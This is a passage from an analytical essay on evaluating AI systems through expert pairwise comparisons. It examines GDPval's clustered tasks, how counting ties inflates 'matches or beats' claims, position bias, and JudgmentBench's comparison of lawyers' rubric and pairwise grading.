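GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per system cover only 220 tasks. Each task has nine comparisons, all against the same human deliverable. If that deliverable is unusually good, the AI system tends to lose all nine, and if the task suits the AI system, it may win most of them. Nine verdicts on one task are therefore weaker evidence of a system's general ability than nine verdicts on different tasks, even if the graders work independently.

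A standard formula converts such data into an equivalent number of independent comparisons:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of comparisons, m is the number per task, and r is the correlation between comparisons on the same task. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report r. If it were 0.4, the 1,980 comparisons would give about as much information as 470 independent ones, and the margin of error for a system near parity would be 4.5 points instead of 2.2. If all nine verdicts on each task were identical, the margin would be 6.6 points. A 3-point lead would therefore exceed the margin of error if r were 0, but not if r were 0.4.

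Researchers can avoid guessing r by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies. Fiedler recommends resampling at the level that matches the study's design. For a claim about tasks in general, this would mean drawing whole GDPval tasks with all nine comparisons attached. Patwardhan and colleagues instead calculated the confidence intervals for their agreement figures by keeping the deliverables fixed and resampling the grades within each one. Their intervals show how agreement might vary with different grades on the same work, but not with different tasks.

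Clustering also makes it harder to decide how to spend a grading budget. Having a fourth person grade an existing deliverable can help correct grading mistakes, but it doesn't show how the system would do on a new task. Spending the money on a new task with one grader makes the win rate more precise without reducing the pull toward 50 percent.

### Error or taste

All of these corrections assume that each pair has a true winner. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, so human judgment can serve as the truth. The HIV study could compare the rapid test with a more accurate laboratory test, but GDPval has only the judgments of experts who disagree.

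Some of that disagreement probably comes from differences in taste rather than error (see Section 1). *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends removing disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, and recording and studying disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience.

If experts disagreed only because their tastes differed, a win rate of 31% would mean that a randomly chosen expert preferred the AI deliverable 31% of the time. The figure would need no correction, and lowering it to 20% would discard the preferences of real experts. A majority vote would also measure something different. Suppose that for every pair of legal memos, 30% of lawyers prefer the AI system's. Its win rate is 30% when one lawyer judges each pair, about 22% when a majority of three decides, and zero when the whole profession votes. The 30% figure is the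 relevant one for a client whose memo will go to one unknown lawyer.

Win rates alone cannot show which account is right, because opposite tastes can cancel out and look like indifference (Section 1). For this reason, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) stresses the need to consider who made each choice.

The most useful additional data would be the repeat verdicts mentioned in Section 1. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, use this approach to study choices between gambles. They assume that a person's true preference stays the same within one block of questions, so that any reversal within the block is a random error. Let R be the rate at which graders repeat their own verdicts, A the agreement between different graders, and S the share of pairs on which two graders' settled preferences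 match. If random slips are independent and equally common on all pairs,

2S − 1 = (2A − 1) / (2R − 1)

With A at 71%, the possible results would mean very different things:

| Graders repeat their own verdict | Random slips per verdict | Settled preferences match |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 18% | 100% |
| 77% | 13% | 89% |
| 85% | 8% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 71% |

The rows range from all disagreement being random error (top), in which case the original correction is right, to none of it being random error (bottom). If graders repeated 85% of their verdicts, an observed win rate of 31% would correct to about 27% instead of 20%, which would be the share of settled expert preferences that favour the AI system. The second row uses the average repeat rate that Clayton and colleagues found, but that rate comes from members of the public making quick choices in a survey, and it is a poor guide to how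 consistent engineers are when they study two designs for over an hour.

Repeat grading would be harder to arrange for GDPval than for a survey. Clayton and colleagues surveyed 9,472 people, and none reported noticing that a question had come up twice. An engineer would almost certainly remember a test bench from the same afternoon and might repeat the earlier verdict to be consistent. Waiting several months would weaken the memory, but the engineer's preferences could change, and those changes would look like random errors.

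Repeat verdicts also can't distinguish a preference from a repeated mistake, like that of the accountants in Section 1 who twice chose the forecast that left out the loan repayments. Researchers could point out the omission after graders have given their verdicts and ask them to choose again. Accountants who switch had missed the error, while those who still choose the same forecast are expressing a preference, though perhaps one that clients shouldn't share.

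## Ties, presentation order and the win-or-tie score

Graders declare many ties, and the way researchers count them can change a headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 "matches or beats professionals across 44 occupations". This claim is based on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, which gives the system a win-or-tie rate of 83.0% on GDPval. Because every tie counts as a success for the AI system, work of exactly professional quality would score more than 50%, the baseline most readers will use.

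### Where parity lies

Suppose two sources of work are equally good and graders declare a tie in a share t of comparisons. Each source wins half of the remaining comparisons, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

parity = (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

At parity, each source matches or beats the other in 55% of comparisons if graders tie 10% of them, and in 65% if they tie 30%.

The poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows a "50% parity line" alongside its win-or-tie rates, but 50% marks parity only if graders never declare ties. A system with 35 wins, 20 ties and 45 losses would score 55%, above the line, even though it loses more often than it wins.

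If S is the win-or-tie rate, wins outnumber losses only when the share of ties is below 2S − 1. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, which puts the limit at 66%, so it won against the professionals more often than it lost unless about two thirds or more of the comparisons were ties, which is unlikely. For a score of 55%, the limit is only 10%.

### One set of verdicts, three scores

Researchers can count a tie as a win, count it as half a win, or drop it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and clearly won 49.8%. In 1,000 comparisons, that would be 498 wins, 211 ties and 291 losses. The score is 70.9% if ties count as wins, 60.4% if they count as half-wins, and 63.1% (498 / 789) if they are dropped.

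| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties (published) | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins (published) | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties (by subtraction) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Parity for wins or ties | 51.7% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| Ties as half a win | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Ties dropped | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| "No ties" (published) | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

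From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points, 14 from wins and 18 from ties. Turning a loss into a tie is progress, but the win-or-tie rate that marks parity also rose by 9 points. The choice of measure also affects the comparison between the two versions of GPT-5.2, since Pro leads Thinking by only 3 points on wins or ties but by 10 points on clear wins.

The half-credit score is the easiest to interpret because parity is always 50%. It is as far from 50% as the win-or-tie rate is from the parity point for that rate. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, this distance is about 10 points. Dropping ties from the calculation also keeps parity at 50% but exaggerates the lead when ties are common. A system with 6 wins, 4 losses and 90 ties would score 60%, although graders could hardly tell its work from its competitor's.

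The three scores differ even more in *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. Human graders made 4,270 blinded comparisons between the slides of ten agent set-ups and declared a tie in 30% of them. One set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 with a specialised slide-making toolkit, had 72 wins, 152 ties and 133 losses against the other nine. Its win-or-tie rate is 63%, its half-credit score 41%, and its score without ties 35%. A press release could truthfully claim that the set-up "matches or beats" its competitors in most comparisons, although the set-up lost nearly twice as often as it won.

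Win-or-tie rates can also put systems in the wrong order. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates on GDPval of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If graders had tied 20% of GPT-5.5's comparisons and 8% of Claude's, Claude would lead on half-credit scores, 76.3% to 74.9%. These tie shares are invented but fall within the range in the table above.

Reporting the tie share avoids most of these problems. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) calculates win rates without ties but publishes the tie rate separately, so readers can work out the other two scores. Epoch AI charts GDPval's win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, so its default chart uses a different measure from OpenAI's headlines.

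### What "win rate" means in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues use "win rate" inconsistently. In their cost analysis, they define it as how often graders rate the AI deliverable "better" than the human one. But their table gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0%, which is close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later published for wins or ties and well above the 35.5% for clear wins, so the table seems to count ties as wins. If so, the 12.5% for GPT-4o in the same table also includes ties, which makes GPT-4o's results even harder to reconcile with graders who err 18% of the time.

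The difference affects the estimated savings. In the simplest scenario, a professional asks the AI system for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the deliverable isn't good enough:

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

If the review takes 109 minutes and the task takes 404, a win rate of 39.0% saves about 44 minutes per task, and a win rate of 35.5% saves about 30. Counting ties as wins is reasonable here, since a professional gains nothing by redoing work that is already as good as their own. But two tied deliverables may both be poor, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the possibility that the human deliverable is undesirable too.

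TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% as how often the model did better than an expert, but the figure includes ties.

### Comparisons, deliverables, tasks and dollars

Patwardhan and colleagues write that graders rated 47.6% of Claude's deliverables as good as or better than the human ones. In the next sentence, they write that AI deliverables matched or outperformed the experts' in "just over half the tasks". These statements could both be true if the first counts comparisons and the second counts tasks. If a system won or tied six of the nine comparisons on each of 115 tasks, and an average of 2.4 on the other 105, it would win or tie 47.6% of all comparisons but a majority of the comparisons on 52% of tasks.

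A slip is more likely, because OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the same result as "just under half the tasks". Still, the choice of unit can change a headline figure substantially. GDPval has three AI deliverables per task, and a looser rule could credit a system with any task on which at least one of them wins or ties. If each deliverable independently had a 47.6% chance of winning or tying, the system would succeed on 86% of tasks under that rule.

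*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, weights tasks by their dollar value. A win or a tie earns the full value, and a loss earns nothing. The study calls this rule conservative about partial credit. It is conservative for losses, since a usable deliverable earns nothing if the professional's was better, but generous for ties, which earn as much as wins. Weighting by money also gives a few tasks a lot of influence. The 220 tasks in GDPval's gold subset are worth $398 on average, but the most valuable is worth $4,114, or 4.7% of the total, so a tie instead of a loss on that task could raise the score by almost 5 points. With equal weights, it would raise the score by less than half a point. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI systems do worse on longer tasks, which tend to be worth more, so weighting by money would probably lower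 their scores.

### Models that estimate ties

The Bradley-Terry model in Section 1 does not allow for ties, so researchers often count a tie as half a win for each side, as Fan and colleagues do. Two older extensions of the model estimate how readily graders declare ties.

In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, a grader names a winner only if the perceived difference in quality exceeds a threshold h:

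P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵢ − wⱼ − h))

Swapping i and j in the formula gives the probability that j wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If h is zero, ties never occur and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If two deliverables are equally good, an h of 0.62 gives a 30% chance of a tie.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead ties the chance of a tie to the chances of winning:

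P(tie) = ν √(P(i beats j) × P(j beats i))

A larger ν means more ties. The ratio of wins to losses in this model depends only on the quality of the work, so with two competitors the model gives the same result as dropping the ties.

If graders had to choose a winner, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that GPT-5.2 Thinking would win 60.9% of comparisons, and Davidson's predicts 63.1%. OpenAI does not define the "no ties" row in the table, but it may report forced choices. The row's figures clearly don't come from dropping ties. They are within 0.2 points of Rao and Kupper's predictions for all three systems, as one would expect if graders had also made a forced choice, but they are also within 0.7 points of the half-credit scores, so other explanations are possible.

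Ties rose from 3.3% for GPT-5 to 21.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Graders tie more often when two deliverables are close in quality, but GPT-5 was about as far below parity as GPT-5.2 Thinking was above it. With the tie parameter ν fitted to GPT-5, Davidson's model predicts only about 3% ties for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Something else must have changed, such as the graders, their instructions or the kinds of faults they saw. For example, GPT-5's stray black squares may have settled many comparisons that would otherwise have been ties.

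### Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

Forcing graders to choose eliminates ties and can reveal slight preferences. If graders who would have declared a tie still lean toward the AI deliverable 54% of the time, only a forced choice will show it. But if they have no preference, their forced choices add random noise. If AI and human work then win equally often and 30% of comparisons would be ties, counting each tie as half a win gives a margin of error about 16% smaller than forced choice does for the same number of independent comparisons.

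When ties are optional, the score also depends on how readily graders declare them. Suppose two lawyers judge quality identically, but one declares a tie in 5% of comparisons and the other, who is more cautious, in 35%. If the AI and human work are equally good, the win-or-tie rate is 52.5% with the first lawyer and 67.5% with the second. A company could therefore raise its score by 15 points by hiring more cautious graders, without improving the work.

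The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect. Ties will be rare if graders may declare one only when they find no difference between two tax memos, and common if they may declare one whenever a client wouldn't care which memo arrived. GDPval's option, "as good as", leaves graders to decide how small a difference has to be. The ReFigBench instructions also leave this open, but they require graders to mark each tie as a shared success or a shared failure. GDPval could easily add this requirement, which would be useful to a hospital that should care whether an AI system's care plan tied with a nurse's because both were good or because both were bad.

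Ties affect agreement figures too. Fan and colleagues tested a judge model against their human graders. The judge agreed with the human in 72% of comparisons where the human had named a winner. Agreement fell to 53%, with a kappa of 0.28, when they included ties and counted judge scores within 2 points of each other as tied. They compare the 72% favourably with the 59% agreement between human graders, but do not make clear whether the 59% leaves out ties. If it includes them, it should be compared with the 53%, and the judge agreed with humans less often than humans agreed with each other.

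### Which deliverable comes first

A grader has to read one deliverable before the other, and the order can influence the verdict. In a 2009 experiment by Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues, people who tasted several samples of the same wine and chose a favourite tended to prefer the first. Tasting wine is very different from reviewing a spreadsheet for an hour, but long deliverables also strain the grader's memory, which worried Bramley (Section 1). Clayton and colleagues swapped the options when they repeated a survey question, so a habit of choosing the option in a particular position may also explain some of the reversals they found.

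Judge models can have a much stronger position bias. Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed each judge model pairs of similar chatbot answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and chose whichever answer came first in 30%. An early version of Claude was consistent in only 24% of cases and chose the first answer in 75%. These models are now old, and the answers were similar by design, which makes position matter more.

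Suppose graders choose the first deliverable regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons and judge the rest correctly. A system at parity would score 60% if its deliverable always came first and 40% if it always came second. Putting it first in half of the comparisons brings the score back to 50%. But even with a balanced order, a system with a true win rate of 80% would score 74%, the same as if graders made random errors 10% of the time.

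*Joules-to-GDP* balances the positions for its judge model, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* assigns them at random. Random assignment works nearly as well in large samples. If the system at parity happened to come first in 60 of 100 comparisons, it would score 52%. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of how to train AI agents for professional tasks, includes a prompt that tells the judge model never to favour a submission because of its position. The instruction may help, but only swapping the order can show whether the model follows it. The statement that GDPval's items "were not randomized" does not make clear whether the position of the human deliverable varied.

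With a judge model, researchers can show every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This works well with half-credit scoring but badly with a win-or-tie rate. If a judge always chose the first deliverable, every comparison would be a tie, and every AI system would "match or beat" professionals 100% of the time. Half-credit scoring would give each system 50%, which is the correct result for a judge with no information about quality.

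Human graders who saw the same pair in both orders would remember it, so it's better to give each order to different graders. GDPval's nine comparisons per task can't be split evenly, but five graders could see the human deliverable first on one task and four on the next.

### What a second professional would score

The parity formula assumes that a typical professional would win as often as they lost against the reference deliverable. GDPval cannot test this, because each task has only one human deliverable. Good and bad references partly offset each other over 220 tasks. But the results for a single occupation depend on five human deliverables, so one unusually careful accountant could noticeably lower every AI system's score for accounting.

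The references may also differ consistently from typical professional work, because the experts who wrote the tasks also produced the references. These experts based the requests on their own work and knew what they wanted, whereas a second professional would have only the written request and the files. Reviewers checked that another member of the occupation could complete each task, but not that this person would do it equally well. Suppose second professionals won 34% of comparisons with the task writers, tied 18% and lost 48%. Their win-or-tie rate would be 52%, and Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be about 4 points short. The parity formula gives 59% for the same share of ties, which would make Claude seem 11 points short.

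Patwardhan and colleagues report no comparison between two professionals' deliverables. In machine translation, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft made a similar comparison in 2018, using scores instead of pairwise verdicts. They had people rate several human translations of the same Chinese news articles alongside machine translations. The official reference translation scored well below a professional translation that the researchers had commissioned. A machine translation scoring between the two would have rated above or below human work, depending on which human translation it was compared with.

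A second professional could complete each GDPval task, and graders could compare the result with the reference deliverable without knowing that both were human work. This would measure how often graders call two human deliverables a tie and how often a qualified professional loses. If other experts then rated the losing deliverables, as they did for GPT-5, the ratings would also show whether professionals produce catastrophic work more or less often than GPT-5 does. At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues use, 220 new deliverables would cost about $79,000, and having three graders judge each one would cost about $57,000 more.

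## JudgmentBench: lawyers grading the same work by rubric and by pairwise choice

GDPval has no independent record of which deliverable was better. Yang and colleagues tried to create one in JudgmentBench, the study of practising lawyers from Section 1. They had an AI model write legal work at three intended levels of quality, then tested how well lawyers could recover the intended order, either by choosing between two deliverables or by scoring each one with a rubric.

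### Building the quality differences in

A fair test of two grading methods needs a standard independent of both. Agreement between graders and case outcomes are unsuitable for the reasons in Section 1, so Yang and colleagues built differences in quality into the work being graded.

JudgmentBench uses 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen are transactional tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client, and fourteen are litigation tasks, such as charting the harms a witness describes in a deposition. Each task has a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, written by legal experts and reviewed by others. The rubrics award points for required content, structure and style, and subtract points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

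Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the deliverables. Each prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance) and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions for each task at each level, for a total of 4,500 deliverables.

A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years of practice compared this approach with alternatives, such as using models of different sizes, and concluded that the prompted differences realistically reflected how junior lawyers' work varies. The lawyer also helped refine the formatting over two rounds. As a second check, GPT-5.4 compared deliverables from adjacent levels. It rated "excellent" above "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" above "intermediate" in 67.

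These checks support the general approach, but they don't show that the intended order is right for every pair. A model told to be merely good will sometimes write a better memo than one told to be excellent, so even a perfect grader would sometimes disagree with the intended order.

### How the lawyers graded

Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven came from two large US law firms and worked unpaid through their firms' pro bono programmes. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited and paid the other 40. The lawyers were told in the instructions that an AI model had written the work.

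For each task, a lawyer received one deliverable from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared each pair, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched methods after every task. No lawyer graded the same task both ways, and two lawyers working on one task usually saw different versions of the work, although Yang and colleagues describe the two sets of judgments as coming from the same experts on the same items.

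The study produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments, so about 17 lawyers graded each task by each method.

| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the lawyers' order matches the intended one, −1 when it is reversed, and 0 on average for random orders. Yang and colleagues calculated it for each task, using a Bradley-Terry model for the pairwise choices and average scores for the rubrics, and averaged the results. The pairwise choices put all three levels in the intended order on at least 22 of the 30 tasks. The rubrics put each pair of levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable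 from chance.

The second row comes from a revised version of the paper and shows a much smaller advantage for pairwise choice. A single lawyer's choice between two deliverables was 13 percentage points more likely to match the intended order than a comparison of their rubric scores. The rubric comparison matched when the deliverable from the higher level received the higher score, and equal scores counted as half a match.

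Both methods involved three new deliverables per task, so the difference in time does not come from how much the lawyers had to read. But two minutes is very little time to check legal work. Some tasks came with source documents of more than 100 pages, which the instructions allowed lawyers to skim, and GDPval's comparisons took more than an hour on average. Most of JudgmentBench's pairwise choices therefore probably reflect how the work read rather than whether its citations were correct.

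### How weak verdicts add up to a strong ranking

Suppose that each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the deliverable from the higher level. Among 17 lawyers, an average of 11.4 will choose it, and the number will typically vary by about 2 in either direction. The higher level loses the vote only if it gets 8 votes or fewer, which happens about 7% of the time. The same calculation for other panels gives these chances of a correct majority:

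| Lawyers in the panel | Each right 66.9% of the time | Each right 54.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 54% |
| 3 | 74% | 56% |
| 17 | 93% | 64% |
| 51 | 99% | 73% |

The pooled pairwise choices ordered 91% of pairs of levels correctly, close to the 93% in the table. The rank correlation of 0.908 therefore applies to panels of about 17 lawyers. GDPval uses three graders for each deliverable, and with panels of that size, about a quarter of the majority verdicts would contradict the intended order.

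The panels also ranked levels of quality rather than individual documents. Seventeen lawyers who mostly read different versions can show that the "excellent" prompt tends to produce better work on a task, but not that a particular memo is better than another. This is enough for ranking AI systems, but not for choosing which memo to send to a client.

A rubric can cause all the graders on a panel to make the same error, and enlarging the panel does not correct a shared error (Section 1). Yang and colleagues explain that pooled rubric scores converge on whatever the rubric rewards on average, which may differ from the intended order.

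JudgmentBench's stability analysis also shows that individual verdicts were noisy but the average was steady. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. This low agreement is close to the 55.7% expected from the formula in Section 3 if lawyers judge independently and each match the intended order 66.9% of the time. But leaving out any one lawyer changed the overall match rate by less than a percentage point, to between 66.1% and 67.5%.

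The 55.3% should not be compared with GDPval's 71%. JudgmentBench's lawyers usually saw different versions, one model wrote both deliverables in every pair, and GDPval's figure includes half credit for near misses.

The 66.9% is also consistent with lawyers being wrong less than a third of the time. If the intended order were correct in only 80% of pairs, lawyers with an error rate of 22% would produce the same figure.

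### Length and other surface features

Yang and colleagues tried to predict the lawyers' choices without using the legal content. Their statistical models used only word count, sentence and word length, two readability scores, and the number of headings and list items. They tested the models on tasks not used to fit them and measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison that the first deliverable won than to one that it lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

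| Grader | AUC from surface features | Pairwise choices that match the intended order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 59.9% |
| Lawyers | 0.67 | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.75 | 70.2% |

A more complete memo will usually be longer and have more headings, so an AUC of 0.67 does not prove that appearance swayed the lawyers. But the graders whose choices were easiest to predict from surface features also matched the intended order most often. One explanation is that more consistent graders are easier to predict from anything related to quality. A more worrying one is that the "excellent" prompt mainly produced longer documents, so graders who favour length matched the intended order more often.

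A further test supports the second explanation. Yang and colleagues generated new deliverables to word-count targets that reversed the usual relationship between length and intended quality. The win rate of the "excellent" deliverables fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They caution that rewriting a deliverable to a word count may change more than its length. A shorter memo may, for example, leave out a useful argument. Even so, the result considerably weakens the main finding. If "excellent" work is usually longer, someone could recover much of the intended order just by counting words, so recovering that order is weak evidence that a method detects good legal work.

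### Experienced lawyers matched the intended order least

Yang and colleagues suggest that legal work has qualities, such as strategic judgment, that experienced lawyers recognise but can't easily put into a rubric. They also tentatively report a more consistent advantage for pairwise choice among highly experienced lawyers. The match rates for single judgments point the other way:

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
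|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The most experienced lawyers' pairwise choices were barely better than chance, although these lawyers should have benefited most from the method if it worked by drawing on tacit expertise. The groups are small, and the veterans may have been less careful. They may also have disagreed with the prompt's description of excellent legal work, perhaps because they prefer a short answer to an exhaustive one. In that case, the intended order would be a poor standard for judging their choices. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience approved the construction, but that was one person's opinion of the approach.

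Yang and colleagues' other explanation is that comparing is mentally easier than assigning a score. This fits these figures better because it predicts an advantage at every level of experience.

### Why the rubrics did badly

Most of the rubric criteria did not distinguish the deliverables. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria that award points, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, if a criterion awards a point for identifying a termination clause, two memos that identify it both receive the point, even if one explains the clause far better. When "excellent" work was compared with "good" work, the excellent work scored higher on a criterion in 13.3% of comparisons and lower in 11.1%.

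The criteria covered much of what the prompts varied. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. Depth and nuance therefore had less effect on the score.

Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results. Without them, "good" outscored "intermediate" on the rubric in 63% of tasks instead of 60%, and "excellent" outscored "intermediate" in 63% instead of 57%. "Excellent" outscored "good" in 53% of tasks either way.

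They mattered far more when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics:

| GPT-5.4's average rubric points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points awarded | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Net score | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The "excellent" work earned the most points but also lost the most, so it finished last. Without deductions, GPT-5.4's scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. A longer memo has more room for irrelevant passages, and these rubrics deduct points for every occurrence, so the deductions may just penalise length. But the longer memos may also have contained more false statements, in which case the deductions reflect real faults that a lawyer making a two-minute comparison could easily miss. Checking the deducted items against the source documents would help settle this, and Yang and colleagues have released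 the tasks and judgments.

### Judge models on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues had eight judge models grade the deliverables by both methods, and all eight matched the intended order more often when comparing than when using the rubric. Five of them show the range:

| Judge model | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
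| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, but this doesn't make it a better judge of legal work. Another Claude model wrote the deliverables, and the two models may apply similar standards for "excellent" work. The result does show that the three prompts produced recognisably different work. The lawyers either missed many of those differences or did not consider them improvements.

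Matching the intended order also doesn't guarantee agreement with lawyers. Yang and colleagues compared how the judge models and the lawyers ordered the three levels. For pairwise choice, the average rank correlation was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. For rubrics, it was 0.200 and 0.242, respectively.

### One model's work, and the companies involved

Every deliverable came from the same model and followed the same formatting rules. This removes the clues to authorship that weakened GDPval's blinding, but it also removes much of the variety of real legal work. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. He also notes that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

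Yang and colleagues have partly answered the first objection. They generated deliverables with mixed profiles, such as excellent depth but only intermediate precision, and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs. It matched the intended order in 58% of pairwise choices and 45% of rubric comparisons, about the same gap as before. But no lawyers graded the mixed profiles, and the prompts still defined which deliverable was better.

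The study includes no human-written work, so it can't show whether pairwise choice works equally well when a lawyer's terse email is compared with a model's neatly structured memo. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, by Stone, Salinas and colleagues, compares AI and human answers to short contract law questions in a blinded evaluation, but short tutoring answers are very different from a deal memo or a brief. Julian Nyarko worked on both studies.

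Harvey and Snorkel AI had authors on the JudgmentBench paper. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics, and Snorkel AI recruited most of the lawyers. Harvey doesn't obviously benefit from the result, since the study makes the rubrics in Harvey's own benchmark look weak. Snorkel AI supplies expert judgments to AI developers, so it could gain from a finding that such judgments are valuable. The choice of standard probably affected the result more than either company's interest.

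### The case for rubrics

Suppose a client asks which terms of a services agreement a change of control would trigger, and the memo misses a clause that lets the supplier terminate. If the rubric has a line for that clause, the grader records the omission there, so another lawyer can check it and the author can correct the memo. If the grader records only a preference for a different memo, neither can tell from the grade what was missed. GDPval's graders reduce this problem by writing down their reasons, but they don't have to address the same points in every comparison.

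A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough. If all three memos miss the termination clause, one of them will still come first. For this reason, Nagl considers pairwise choice better suited to leaderboards than to examinations, where a candidate needs reasons and a grade that doesn't depend on who else sat the exam. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend pairwise choice as the default for legal benchmarks, with rubrics for cases that require a diagnosis.

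Nagl also describes evidence that rubrics can work well. In a study of 205 student answers to four US law-school finals, GPT-5 graded with compressed versions of the professors' rubrics, and its grades correlated with theirs at 0.78 to 0.93. Pairwise comparison using the rubrics did no better. The professors probably graded by much the same criteria, so using their grades as the standard favoured rubrics, just as JudgmentBench's test may have favoured long documents.

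But grading with a rubric can miss a fatal error too. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, an AI grader gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, even though it had the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

High agreement on rubric scores doesn't rule out such failures. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice with about 12,500 rubric items, chose its judge model by how closely its scores matched those of three legal experts. This shows that a model can apply a rubric much as experts do, but not that the total score measures the quality of the work. Nagl reports a moderate reliability of 0.44 for JudgmentBench's rubric scores, yet those scores barely reflected the intended order.

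*LegalRewardBench* (2026) combines rubrics with pairwise choice. Legal annotators write a rubric, and an automatic scorer uses it to find pairs of answers with clearly different scores. A human annotator then checks each pair against the rubric, and the benchmark keeps only the pairs on which the annotator and scorer agree. This gives each preference a stated basis, but because the annotator and scorer use the same rubric, both may overlook a fault it omits. The remaining pairs are also those on which disagreement was least likely. Yang and colleagues propose a looser combination, in which graders use the rubric as a guide but still choose between the deliverables as a whole. A lawyer comparing two memos would then know to look for the termination clause, and could still prefer the memo that explains it better.

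## Polish, length and formatting in expert preferences

Length may explain much of the lawyers' success in JudgmentBench, and GPT-5 seems to have lost many of its comparisons in GDPval because of layout. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to fix GPT-5's formatting faults, including the black squares from Section 2, and measured how the win rate changed.

### GDPval's formatting experiment

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote one general prompt for all tasks. In it, they told GPT-5 to avoid emojis and unusual characters, use common fonts, make charts large enough to read and keep its covering message to four sentences. Before submitting, GPT-5 had to convert every page or slide to an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. It also had to match each instruction in the request to the part of the deliverable that addressed it.

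| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs with black squares | over half | none |
| PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5 inspected its deliverables as images | 15% | 97% |
| Win rate | | 5 points higher |

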